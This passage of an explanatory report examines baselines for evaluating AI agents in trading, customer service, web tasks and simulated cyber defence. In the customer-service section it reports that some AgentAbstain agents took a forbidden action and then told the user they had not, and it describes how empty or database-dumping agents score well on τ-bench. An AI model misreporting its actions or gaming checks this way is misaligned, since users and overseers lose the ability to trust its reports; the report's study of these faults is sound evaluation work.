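Here r is the agent's return on a given day and c is the return on cash. M is the market's return minus c, S is the return of small companies minus that of SPY, and G is the return of the Nasdaq 100, an index full of growth stocks, minus that of SPY. W is the return of the best recent performers minus that of the worst. The four betas are the agent's exposures to these factors, and e is the day's unexplained remainder. Alpha, the intercept, is the average return that the exposures don't explain.

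In the median run, the exposures accounted for 78 percent of the return, counting gains and losses by their absolute size. None of the 91 alphas differed significantly from zero, but each test had little power, because a single run gives about a year of daily returns and the typical standard error of its alpha was 7.2 percentage points a year. An agent would have needed an alpha of about 14 percent a year to pass, and a very good human investor could fail the same test. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to +0.1, which leaves little room for a positive average.

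The regression also gives each agent one fixed set of exposures for the whole period, even though those exposures changed a great deal. On average, the agents had 69 percent of their money in stocks at the market's peak on February 19, 2020, 14 percent at its low on March 23, and 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the rebound. The formula has no term for this bad timing, so alpha probably includes much of its cost. A negative alpha therefore doesn't prove that an agent picked bad stocks.

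### Random stock swaps

To test stock picking more directly, Wang used a matched random policy. The test replaces the stock in each purchase or sale with a random one from the same industry sector, keeping the day and direction of the trade. The evaluator repeats this 1,000 times and ranks the agent's real decisions among the random ones. An agent without skill should be at the 50th percentile on average, and Wang's runs averaged the 54th. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, compared with the four or five expected at each end by chance alone.

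Wang also replaced all the stocks in each portfolio, keeping the amount in each holding on each day the same. The agents' returns averaged the 48th percentile against portfolios with replacements from the same sector, and the 55th against those with replacements from any sector. Choosing sectors may have helped slightly, but choosing stocks within them didn't.

These swaps remove the effects of the market's movement, the agent's timing, its share of cash and its choice of sector, leaving only its choice of stock. They don't depend on a choice of factors, and they use 9,101 separate decisions instead of 91 final returns. But a test this narrow would not detect the skill of an agent that timed the market well and picked stocks at random.

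Wang then examined what the agents were trading on. All five models that traded actively preferred stocks with good news, but the news score's correlation with the following week's return over SPY was only 0.004. The natural baseline here is the same agent without headlines. In 18 paired runs with two of the models, the return was 0.3 points lower on average without headlines, and 2.2 points lower when each stock's headlines were swapped for another company's. Both intervals include zero, so the news may have added a few points to the return or nothing.

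### GPT-5.6 Luna against five portfolios

The blind runs of GPT-5.6 Luna show how much the verdict on an agent can depend on the baseline or the period alone. The table gives Luna's average return over six runs in each period. The last column compounds the returns from the three periods as if they were consecutive.

| Portfolio | 2022 | 2026 | 2020 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −3.7% | +7.8% | +0.9% | +4.7% |
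| Cash | +1.4% | +3.0% | +0.5% | +5.0% |
| Index fund (SPY) | −18.6% | +12.1% | +17.2% | +6.9% |
| Equal weight | −12.4% | +11.4% | +40.1% | +36.7% |
| Trend rule | −5.9% | +19.0% | +67.4% | +87.5% |
| SPY and cash, same beta | −4.4% | +6.2% | +5.5% | +7.1% |

The cash returns are estimates. The 2022 figure comes from Claude Haiku 5.5, which made only four trades, had a beta of 0.01 and returned 1.4 percent. The 2026 and 2020 figures are assumptions. The 2020 figure is low because US interest rates fell almost to zero in March of that year.

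In 2022 the agent beat the index fund by 14.9 points and the trend rule by 2.2, but lost to cash by 5.1. In 2026 it beat cash by 4.8 points, but lost to the index fund by 4.3 and to the trend rule by 11.2. A developer who wanted a flattering comparison could therefore have used the index fund in 2022 and cash in 2026.

The last row of the table avoids much of this reversal by giving the baseline the agent's own market exposure. Luna's average beta was 0.29 in 2022, so the matching portfolio held 29 percent SPY and 71 percent cash:

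0.29 × (−18.6) + 0.71 × 1.4 = −4.4

With a beta of 0.35 in 2026, the matched portfolio returned 0.35 × 12.1 + 0.65 × 3.0 = 6.2 percent. The agent beat the matched portfolio by 0.7 points in 2022 and by 1.6 in 2026. If cash had returned 2 or 4 percent in 2026 instead of 3, the lead that year would have been 2.3 or 1.0 points. Both leads are fragile because each depends on a single good run out of six. Without that run, the agent would have trailed the matched portfolio in 2022 and tied with it in 2026. In 2020, with a beta of 0.30, the agent fell 4.6 points behind.

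Wang's four-factor alpha for Luna in 2022 is −3.0 percent a year, although the agent beat the simple mix of SPY and cash. This is probably because the agents held less in growth stocks than the market does, and growth stocks fell harder than the rest of the market that year. Comparison with the mix counts the resulting gain as the agent's, while the four-factor regression removes it. Which is fairer depends on whether the owner could and would have made the same choice without the agent. The reported betas also come from the four-factor regression, whereas the mix should use a beta estimated from the market alone.

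Another drawback of a matched portfolio is that no owner could have chosen it in January 2022, because nobody knew then that the agent's beta would be 0.29. An evaluator who needs a baseline that people could have bought can use the beta from an earlier period.

### Studies in which agents beat the baseline

Several studies report that agents beat a simple baseline, but each result may not hold against a different baseline or in a different period. Often nobody has tested another period. Of the 18 studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, only four reported separate results for at least two defined market conditions. Of the ten studies with real prices and complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year.

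*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on trading 20 stocks from the Dow Jones index between March 3 and June 30, 2025. Holding the same stocks in equal amounts returned 0.4 percent, and eight models returned more, up to 2.5 percent. The abstract says that most models struggled to beat holding, but the results section says that most did beat it, which matches the returns.

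This win holds up fairly well against a cash baseline. At 4.3 percent a year, about the US rate at the time, cash would have returned 1.4 percent over the four months, and seven of the models would still have beaten it. The choice of period is a bigger weakness. The agents started with cash and could buy gradually, while the holder bought everything on the first day and held through a 15 percent fall. A steadily rising market would have favored the holder. The results also varied with the stock list. Kimi K2, the model with the best overall ranking, averaged −4.6 percent with five stocks, +3.2 percent with ten and −0.5 percent with thirty.

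*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test called *Agent Market Arena*. The test combined four agent designs with five models and let each combination trade two stocks and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025. The results don't support the paper's conclusion that agents consistently outperform buying and holding.

| Asset | Return from holding | Combinations that beat holding |
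|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9% | 0 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | 16 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Ether | +18.6% | 5 of 20 |

Most combinations of agent design and model beat holding only on the one asset that fell. All five that beat holding on ether used the same agent design, which returned 39.7 percent whichever model it ran on, so they are closer to one success than to five independent ones. The same design lost 29.2 percent on Tesla.

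JPMorgan's experiment covers a much longer period. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reports that the bank's strategists built eight agents, all of which beat both the bank's own rule-based model and a portfolio of 60 percent stocks and 40 percent bonds. 中财网's *摩根大通AI代理回测跑赢60/40组合* (2026) reports that all eight did so on a risk-adjusted basis, and that they used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to sort the economy into four states by growth and inflation, then shifted money between stocks and bonds. 李's *AI基金经理更厉害* reports that the best agent earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than the 60/40 portfolio over 20 simulated years, with lower volatility. At typical returns, that lead would leave an investor with about 14 percent more money after 20 years.

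This comparison is better than most because it uses two baselines, one of which is the bank's current practice. A third baseline would help, a fixed mix with the agent's own average share of stocks. If the agent held 70 percent stocks on average, and stocks beat bonds by 7 points a year, the extra 10 percentage points in stocks would produce its entire 0.7-point advantage. The agent's lower volatility counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the agent could have held more stocks in calm years and fewer in rough ones.

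Changing the baseline can't solve the memory problem, however. The models had read about the 20 years in which they were trading, and a fixed 60/40 portfolio has no such advantage. Shaw (2026), in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried*, writes that the researchers couldn't rule out that the systems had in effect cheated. The strategists themselves warned against treating the simulation as proof that AI can keep beating markets. Memory doesn't always make a model's trading more profitable. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna could recall how individual stocks had moved in 2022 fairly well (a correlation of 0.69 with the real moves), yet Wang found that seeing the real names didn't improve its forecasts. But JPMorgan's agents had to choose only between stocks and bonds, and knowing that stocks crashed in 2008 is easier to use than knowing how one company did in a given month.

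In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid names and dates from the start to keep agents from trading on memory. When ten other models tried to identify both the stock and the date from the masked data, none succeeded more than 1.5 percent of the time. Ten agents then traded stocks in the CSI300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to April 2026. Holding the index returned 36.9 percent. Five agents did better, including Qwen3.6-Plus at 85.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 61.3 percent.

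The researchers then split each day's return into three parts:

portfolio return = common return + Σ (exposure × style return) + selection

The common return is what the stocks earned as a group. The exposures measure how far the portfolio leaned toward each of nine styles, such as volatile stocks or recent winners. Because the exposures come from the agent's actual holdings each day, this method tracks changes in strategy better than Wang's fixed betas do. For Qwen3.6-Plus, the three parts were +41.8 (common return), +29.2 (style) and −0.7 (selection). Its lead over the index therefore came from style, not from picking better stocks within a style. Nine of the ten agents had negative selection, and the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, had +0.2. The four agents with the worst selection also traded the most, so trading costs may explain part of their losses. The nine styles also leave out industries,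 so a good or bad bet on an industry would count as selection.

Qwen3.6-Plus's win disappears against a stronger baseline, even without any attribution. Zhu and colleagues trained 18 conventional forecasting models on prices up to 2022 and let them trade under the same conditions. The best of them made 86.6 percent, slightly more than Qwen3.6-Plus, and its largest fall from a peak was 7.4 percent, compared with 24.5 percent for Qwen3.6-Plus. Picking the best of 18 models in hindsight makes this baseline look stronger than it is, and Wang's trend rule has the same problem. A plain linear model returned 29.6 percent, less than five of the agents.

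An investor who would otherwise have held the index gained from using the five successful agents, whatever the source of their returns. Those gains may not continue in the next period, because the agents favored volatile stocks that had recently moved a lot, a style that was profitable in this market. Wang's agents gained from underweighting growth stocks in 2022 but earned little from doing the same in 2026.

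### Two fleets in production

Agents in real use have done worse than these tests suggest. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed two fleets that their own laboratory had built and found that neither could predict which way prices would move.

In the first fleet, users put real ether into 3,505 accounts, and the agents traded 12 highly speculative tokens called memecoins for 21 days in early 2026. Each trade cost 2.3 percent. The median account kept about half its value and 16.2 percent of accounts made a profit, so most users would have been better off doing nothing. The return on a passive holding is harder to calculate. On March 1, agents for 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. They must have moved the price, so the recorded prices don't show what a holder would have earned without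 them.

The second fleet traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money, on the Hyperliquid exchange. Most accounts were simulated but used live prices. Barton and colleagues compared the agents with 1,961 human traders on the same exchange who had between $1,000 and $100,000 in their accounts. Over four days in August 2026, the agents made money on 41 percent of their completed trades, while the human traders made money on 50 percent of theirs. Both groups held a position for about two hours.

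This human baseline matches the agents on time, venue and account size, but not on exposure. The agents bet on rising prices in about 78 percent of their trades, compared with 60 percent for the people, and used four to five times as much effective leverage. If prices fell during those four days, the agents would have looked worse even with equal skill. The people also came from the exchange's leaderboard and may not be typical traders.

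A longer record supports the poor verdict. From June 8 to July 26 the fleet lost $217,000 at a common fee rate and would have lost $148,000 with no fees, so holding cash would have been much better. The simulation also favored the fleet, because it didn't charge the accounts for slippage (getting a worse price than expected) or for holding positions open.

Barton and colleagues also replaced the agents' decisions about when to close positions with a script. The script kept every position the agents had opened, but closed each one after a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain. This improved the result by 0.39 percent per position, so the script was better than the agents at closing positions. The researchers tried 16 such exit rules, but none made an overall profit from the positions the agents had chosen to open.

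### Whether a smaller drawdown is worth paying for

An agent's defenders can reply that its drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, is often smaller than the index's. Many investors would give up some profit to avoid losing a third of their savings. In the test by Chen and colleagues, all 13 models had smaller drawdowns than the equal-weight portfolio.

The preference is reasonable, but holding more cash also reduces drawdowns and costs almost nothing. An agent should therefore have to beat a part-cash portfolio with about the same drawdown. From the market's peak to its low in the 2020 crash, SPY lost 33.7 percent, while Wang's six blind runs of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the news experiment lost an average of 16.6 percent. The runs limited their losses by cutting stocks from 90 percent of their portfolios to 11 percent. A portfolio of half SPY and half cash would have lost about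 17 percent without any trading. Over the whole period, it would have returned about 9 percent, compared with an average of about 8 percent for the six runs.

The agents' selling protected them no better than holding a fixed half of the portfolio in cash, and cost them slightly more. The average combines very different results from the models, with the three Gemini runs averaging 16.3 percent and the three Luna runs −0.5 percent. The agents sold near the bottom, which weakens the objection that a real investor would have panicked and done the same instead of holding half in cash.

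Wang's experiments with prompts support the same conclusion. In one version, GPT-5.6 Luna had to follow four risk rules, including selling any stock that fell 8 percent below its purchase price. In another, it had to keep 30 percent of its money in cash. The four rules reduced the maximum drawdown by 8.0 points on average, and the cash requirement reduced it by 12.7. Neither changed the return measurably over six pairs of runs. Both versions produced gains in 2022 but losses in 2020, when the market rebounded while the agent was holding cash.

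A few agents did beat a mix of stock and cash with a similar drawdown. Kimi K2 returned 1.9 percent with a drawdown of 11.8 percent in the four-month Dow Jones test. A mix of 78 percent equal-weight stocks and 22 percent cash would have had about the same drawdown and returned roughly 0.6 percent, so lower risk alone doesn't explain the model's 1.3-point lead. In the test by Qian and colleagues, one agent running on GPT-4.1 made 40.8 percent on Tesla with a drawdown of 4.4 percent, while holding the stock made 46.9 percent with a drawdown of 6.3 percent. Putting 69 percent of the money in Tesla would have matched the agent's drawdown and returned 32.4 percent, 8.4 points less than the agent.

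But the size of that second lead depends on how the evaluator measures risk. The agent's daily volatility was 84 percent of Tesla's, and a portfolio with 84 percent in Tesla would have returned 39.4 percent, which cuts the lead to 1.4 points. This smaller lead is probably more reliable over a two-month test, because volatility uses every day of the test while maximum drawdown depends on one bad stretch. The lead also comes from the best of 20 combinations on that stock.

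## Choosing baselines for web and customer-service agents

Evaluators expect to need a baseline for a trading agent because profit has no natural zero. Tests of customer-service agents, which report the share of tasks passed, also need one, because an agent that does nothing can score well above the 0 that most readers will assume. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) reports that such an agent passed 38 percent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used customer-service test, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35 percent.

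### How an empty reply passes

In each τ-bench task, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, a new booking or a refund. The agent talks to this customer, reads and changes the company's database through tools, and must follow a written policy. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes if the final database is identical to the one that the correct actions would produce and the agent's messages contain any facts the task requires. A program checks for these facts by matching text. There were 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks.

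Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, explains the rule and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too if the task requires no particular facts in the reply. This problem was much smaller in the retail tasks, where the empty agent passed only 6 percent. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs the whole database in the chat. It passed 40 percent of the airline tasks and 9.6 percent of the retail tasks, because its output almost certainly includes any required fact.

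The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers whether an agent needs the skill under test to succeed, whether a pass means that the agent succeeded, and whether the benchmark's developers report their results properly. They should report a baseline without AI, such as human experts, and the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Of the ten benchmarks assessed with the checklist, six reported a baseline without AI, but only GAIA reported a score for anything like a trivial agent, in its case a search engine. A do-nothing agent could pass 4.4 percent of the tasks in WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, because the model that graded the answers accepted an empty reply when the right answer was "N/A". Trivial agents cost almost nothing to run, so developers have little reason to leave them out.

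### What later versions changed

Researchers have since corrected many of the τ-bench tasks. *SABER* (2025) found airline tasks with contradictory booking policies, and retail tasks in which customers asked to pay with "the credit card" when they had several on file. In March 2026 Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, released a new version, described in *𝜏³-Bench*, that includes fixes from outside contributors. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks, but none to the airline's policies. Two of the revised tasks depend on the same unclear clause and have opposite answers, so an agent, or a clerk, can't work out when to refuse from the policy alone.

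The fixes didn't stop the empty agent from passing. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) explains that the March version adds a language-model check of statements about the conversation to 112 retail tasks, but only 40 of them contain any statements to check. The airline tasks still use the original two checks. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, ran an empty agent on 146 airline and banking tasks from the successor, τ²-bench. It got full marks on 23, all from the 50-task airline set, so its airline score is about 46 percent, higher than in the original.

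Correcting the tasks may have raised this floor. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned-up set of 26 airline tasks lists the faults that led to the removal of the others. One was answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights against the policy. With a corrected key, the right response is to refuse, so the empty agent passes.

The obvious fix is to require the agent to tell the customer that it is refusing, and why. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, partly addresses the problem by having a language model score how well the agent followed the policy, but the score does not affect the result. Zhang and colleagues needed tasks with reliable checks for their own research, so they dropped the faulty ones. This is quick and removes the floor, but the remaining tasks no longer test whether an agent can refuse.

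A test can also be unsound even if the empty agent fails it. On 33 other tasks, the empty agent failed, but the checks accepted about half of the runs in which an agent skipped a required step or got one detail slightly wrong. An evaluator should therefore test the checks with almost-correct runs as well as empty ones.

### Reading a score beside the floor

Suppose an airline test has 100 tasks, the empty agent passes 38, and a new agent passes 45. The new agent's lead is 7 tasks, or (45 − 38) / (100 − 38) = 0.11 on the normalized scale. If we read either figure as the agent's success at real work, we assume that it passed every task the empty agent passed. But it may have passed quite different ones, as these three invented agents show.

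| Agent | Passed of 38 refusal tasks | Passed of 62 action tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 38 | 7 (11%) | 45 |
| Mixed | 20 | 25 (40%) | 45 |
| Eager | 5 | 40 (65%) | 45 |

The timid agent is nearly useless because it helps only 7 of the 62 customers who should get what they want. The eager agent helps most of them but mishandles 33 of the 38 requests it should refuse. Subtracting the baseline's score gives both agents the same lead of 7. The evaluator can show the difference between them by saving each task's result and reporting the two groups separately, which takes no extra effort.

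Splitting the results also reveals harm. If a task requires no particular facts and the right outcome is an unchanged database, an agent can fail it only by changing the database, unless the run breaks down. An agent that scores below the empty agent's 38 percent must have failed some of these tasks, most likely by changing the database wrongly. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists 13 agents with scores from 21.3 to 58.8 percent, four of them below 38 percent. The lowest must have failed at least (38 − 21.3) / 38, or 44 percent, of the tasks that the empty agent passes, and more if it completed any other task. Some of these failures may be due to errors in the answer key, since 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems.

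Scores have risen a great deal since then. Sierra reported in 2026 that leading models routinely pass more than 80 percent of the airline, retail and telecom tasks. A score of 80 percent on the airline tasks is still ambiguous, because an agent that does nothing passes 46 percent of them. An agent with that score may have completed anywhere from 63 percent to all of the tasks that require action.

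The March release also added banking tasks in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The empty agent passes none of them, so every success involves some work. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time of release, passed 25.5 percent of the banking tasks on the first try but only 9.3 percent when it had to succeed four times out of four. The empty agent's 38 percent on the original airline tasks doesn't fall with repetition, because it does the same thing every time. Requiring repeated success therefore improves the empty agent's score relative to a real agent's.

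### Pairing action with restraint

A test can also be designed so that an agent can't score well by always acting or never acting. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should act in one task and hold back in the other, and the two tasks differ in only one detail of the request, the environment or the tools. In one task where the agent should hold back, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The file is labeled 2024, but the official registry lists 2025 as the approved version, so the agent should stop and ask.

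An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts fails every task that calls for restraint, and one that always refuses fails every task that calls for action, so both score 0. If an agent ignores the content and acts with probability p, its chance of getting both right is at most

p × (1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Random choice between acting and refusing therefore scores at most 25 percent.

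When a task calls for restraint, the agent has to refuse explicitly or ask for clarification to pass, and a language model judges whether it did. In the 131 pairs that involve changing something, a program also checks whether the agent took the critical action. In 17.8 percent of the runs that called for restraint, the agent held back but never said so. A check of the database alone would have passed these runs, even though the user wouldn't have known what had happened.

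Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4 percent. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6 percent of the tasks that called for action and 59.1 percent of those that called for restraint. Multiplying the two gives 47.6 percent, close to the average paired score of 45.7 percent, so a model's success on one half of a pair barely predicts its success on the other. All 17 models predate the leading models of late 2026, and each ran every task only once. Language models wrote the tasks, but three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated at least 94 percent of them as well designed.

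The paired score is good at exposing an agent that can't tell the two situations apart, but it gives restraint as much weight as action. A firm may get far fewer requests that it should refuse than requests that it should carry out. Suppose it gets 1,000 requests and should refuse 50. At the success rates that Liu and colleagues measured, Gemini 3 Flash would handle 871 of the legitimate requests and mishandle 28 of those it should refuse. Claude Opus 4.7 would handle 727 and mishandle 10 or 11. Opus has the higher paired score (59.4 percent, compared with 39.7), but on these figures the firm should prefer it only if mishandling one request that it should refuse does more harm than leaving about eight legitimate requests unfinished. That could easily be true of bank transfers, but probably isn't true of seat changes.

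### A search engine and an older agent

Agents that use websites can also look better than they are, because a search engine may find most of the answers for them. By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates of nearly 90 percent on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 live websites. For *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a simple agent that writes a Google query, opens a link from the results and checks whether the answer is there. It solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks.

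Online-Mind2Web, a harder follow-up test, has 300 tasks on 136 websites. On a sample of 100 of these tasks, the search agent solved 22 percent. It solved about half of the easy tasks, which take a person five steps or fewer, but only 3 percent of the hard ones, which take 11 or more.

Whether the search agent is a null strategy or a serious competitor depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the aim is to measure how well an agent navigates websites, the search agent shows how many tasks don't test that skill. But somebody who just wants a museum's opening hours doesn't care how the agent found them, and for that person a search engine is current practice.

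Xue and colleagues also had people grade six agents on the full set. The baseline was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Of the five newer agents, only OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 did better than SeeAct, and Operator led with 61 percent. The researchers told all six not to use Google, so that the test would measure navigation. The search agent relied on Google, so its 22 percent isn't a fair baseline for their scores. The fall from nearly 90 percent to 61 percent also has more than one cause, since the tasks were harder and people replaced WebVoyager's automatic grader, which often disagreed with human graders.

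The ranking is now badly out of date, since all six agents are from April 2025 or earlier. Customer-service scores give a rough idea of how quickly agents have improved. The GPT-4o agent scored 35 percent on the airline tasks, while leading models now score 80 percent or more, though on revised tasks. The comparison with SeeAct is still worth copying, because a developer who runs the same old, simple agent on every new test can tell whether a high score comes from a better agent or an easier test.

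### Scripts and direct calls

A firm can automate work on websites without an agent that reads pages and clicks. It can use a fixed script that clicks the same buttons in the same order every time, or a program that skips the pages and sends requests directly to the application programming interface (API) behind them. Most websites don't offer a public API, but their pages usually rely on an internal one.

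In *Internal APIs Are All You Need*, Tham, Garcia and Hahn (2026) compared direct API calls with Playwright, a tool for scripting a browser, on the same information requests across 94 websites. Direct calls averaged 950 milliseconds and the browser averaged 3,404. Tham works for Unbrowse AI, the company behind the system for direct calls, and the faster time applies only when the system has already learned and stored the right call. The test covered only looking up information, not tasks such as refunds or bookings. An agent that has to reason about every page would probably be slower than Playwright, so the direct call's advantage over it would be larger.

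Direct calls can also improve success rates. Tham and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that could use both APIs and a browser did over 24 percent better on WebArena than agents that could only browse.

The usual argument for agents is that scripts break when websites change, and some indirect evidence supports this. Xue and colleagues rechecked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection, and found that 47 percent were no longer valid or had outdated recorded solutions. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken the grading of 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, because the grading programs looked for page elements that had moved or disappeared. A script that depended on those elements would have failed too. The argument is weaker for a firm that automates work on its own booking system, because the firm controls when the pages change and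 can often call the database directly.

Tham and colleagues give a simple condition for choosing a stored call over a new browser session. The fee for the call must be lower than the cost of browsing, which consists of waiting time, computing, the model's reasoning and the expected cost of retrying after a failure. A firm also has to count maintenance, so its comparison becomes

monthly cost = maintenance + requests × (running cost + failure rate × cost of a failure)

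In a hypothetical example, a clerk costs $5 per request and makes no mistakes. A script costs $400 a month to maintain and 1 cent per request, and fails 4 percent of the time. An agent needs no maintenance, costs 40 cents per request and fails 8 percent of the time. Whenever the script or the agent fails, the clerk has to handle the request, which adds $5.

| Method | 200 requests a month | 2,000 requests a month |
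|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Script | $442 | $820 |
| Agent | $160 | $1,600 |

The agent is much cheaper than the clerk at both volumes, and a vendor could truthfully advertise this. But the script is cheaper than the agent above about 680 requests a month. The result also depends on what a failure costs. If a typical failure is a wrong refund that costs $50, the script is cheaper even at 200 requests, at $802 a month compared with $880 for the agent.

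Many firms would do best with a script for common requests and an agent for the rest. In that case, the firm should compare the agent with the clerk only on the requests the script can't handle. These are probably harder than average, so the agent's success rate on all requests would overstate what it adds.

### What a firm should compare

A firm considering a customer-service agent should run the empty agent first, because it is free and shows whether the test is worth using. If the empty agent passes 38 percent of the tasks, the firm should add a check for an explicit refusal, or at least report the tasks it passed separately. The empty agent's score should not otherwise affect the purchase, since no firm would leave its customers without an answer.

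A firm deciding whether to buy an agent should compare it with the firm's existing script or clerks on requests from its own customers. *Lost in Simulation* describes simulated users as unreliable stand-ins for people, so a high score on τ-bench, which uses simulated users, doesn't guarantee success with real customers. Results also depend on whether customers write or call. In Sierra's tests from early 2026, text models without extended reasoning passed about 54 percent of tasks, while voice agents passed 26 to 38 percent when callers had accents, background noise and bad connections. A firm whose customers mostly telephone should compare the agent with its clerks on calls under similar conditions.

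The firm may also have to choose who builds the agent. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a business's records, an existing codebase and a client to question, and asked them to build a complete customer-service agent. The agents from the best setup, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 23.9 percent of the simulated conversations, while a reference version built by experts passed 82.2 percent. If a firm tests only a model-built agent and a clerk does better, the firm may wrongly conclude that agents can't do the job.

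Inaction is the right baseline for finding unwanted changes. The firm can make two copies of its database, let the agent handle a batch of requests in one, and leave the other alone. Any difference between the copies that the requests didn't call for is a side effect. τ-bench makes a similar check by comparing the whole database with the correct version. But Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena and OSWorld check only the parts relevant to the task, so an agent can pass while doing damage elsewhere.

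In live use, staff and customers also change the database, so the firm needs a log of who made each change. Reading the agent's conversations isn't enough, because in 2.6 percent of the AgentAbstain runs that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then told the user that it hadn't.

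## Choosing baselines for cyber agents

A cyber agent's job may be to break into a company's systems so that the owner can fix the weak points, or to keep intruders out, whereas a customer-service agent should leave most of those systems alone. Three questions about cyber agents are easy to confuse: whether the agent can do the task at all, whether it does the task better than existing tools or staff, and how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. An agent that breaks into a test network within an hour can evidently do the task. But if a free program finds the same weakness in ten minutes, a firm has little reason to buy the agent, and if attackers have had that program for years, the agent hardly adds to the danger.

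### A random attacker

Evaluators often compare an agent with one that acts at random to find out whether it can do the task at all. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses this baseline in NetSecGame, a simulator in which an attacker starts on one machine in a small company network and has 100 steps to find certain data and send them to an outside server. The random agent chooses uniformly from the actions that are valid in its current state. The scenario has 1,034 possible actions, but the researchers assume that only 10 to 100 are valid at a typical step. Restricting the random agent to valid actions helps it considerably, because it never wastes a step on a machine it hasn't discovered.

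The researchers trained other agents on five versions of the network that differed only in the machines' addresses, and tested them on a sixth. The random agent won 6 percent of its runs there. Four of the trained agents won between 0 and 3 percent, including one that had won every run on the five training versions. Without the random agent for comparison, a 3 percent success rate might look like a weak but real ability. The best agent, a language model prompted to reason before each action, won 95 percent.

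The choice of measure also affects the comparison. An agent loses one point for each step and ten for each failed action. By total reward, the agent that never won scored −99.0, slightly better than the random agent's −100.9. The comparison doesn't include a fixed attack script, so it can't show whether the language model is better than an existing tool.

### Idle and scripted opponents

In the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests, entrants write a defender and the organizers supply the attackers. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, describe three attackers from the second contest, which takes place in a factory's network. B-line knows the network and takes the shortest route to the most important server. Meander has to explore, and tries to take over each section of the network before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing.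 At every step, the defender loses

0.1 × (user machines taken) + (servers taken) + (1 for restoring a machine) + (10 if the attacker disrupts the main server)

where the first term leaves out the machine on which the attacker starts. The best possible score is 0.

The idle attacker tests whether a defender can tell that nothing is wrong, since defenders lose points for restoring healthy machines. The first contest also used an idle attacker, and *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the winner, which always scored a perfect 0 against it. Both contests used the idle attacker in three of their nine scenarios, so a defender that never acted would have received full marks in a third of them.

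Doing nothing can also look adequate just because the attacker is slow. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) reprints the organizers' scores for four simple defenders.

| Defender | Meander, 30 steps | Meander, 100 steps | B-line, 30 steps | B-line, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | −39.3 | −972.4 | −218.7 | −1,134.0 |
| Random | −33.4 | −566.4 | −154.1 | −726.9 |
| Scripted restoring | −44.3 | −192.6 | −58.3 | −184.3 |
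| Basic trained agent | −7.3 | −22.2 | −8.8 | −30.2 |

Over 30 steps against Meander, the idle defender beats the script, and the random defender beats both. Meander is probably still attacking less important machines, so there is little damage to prevent, and the defender loses a point for every restoration. After 100 steps, the idle defender has lost five times as much as the script. An evaluator who ran only the short test would conclude that the script was worthless. Before using an idle defender as the baseline, the evaluator should check that the attacker has enough skill and time to do serious damage when nobody stops it.

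The simulator can also favor one baseline over another. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that several defensive actions in the second contest didn't work as intended, and that only certain kinds of break-in reliably lowered the defender's score. The scoring fault probably helped the idle defender most, since it suffers the most break-ins. Scripts can also be the strongest competitors available. According to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023), the top entries in the third contest used hand-written rules, and nobody had yet published an efficient learned defender for it.

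### When the idle defender is too easy to beat

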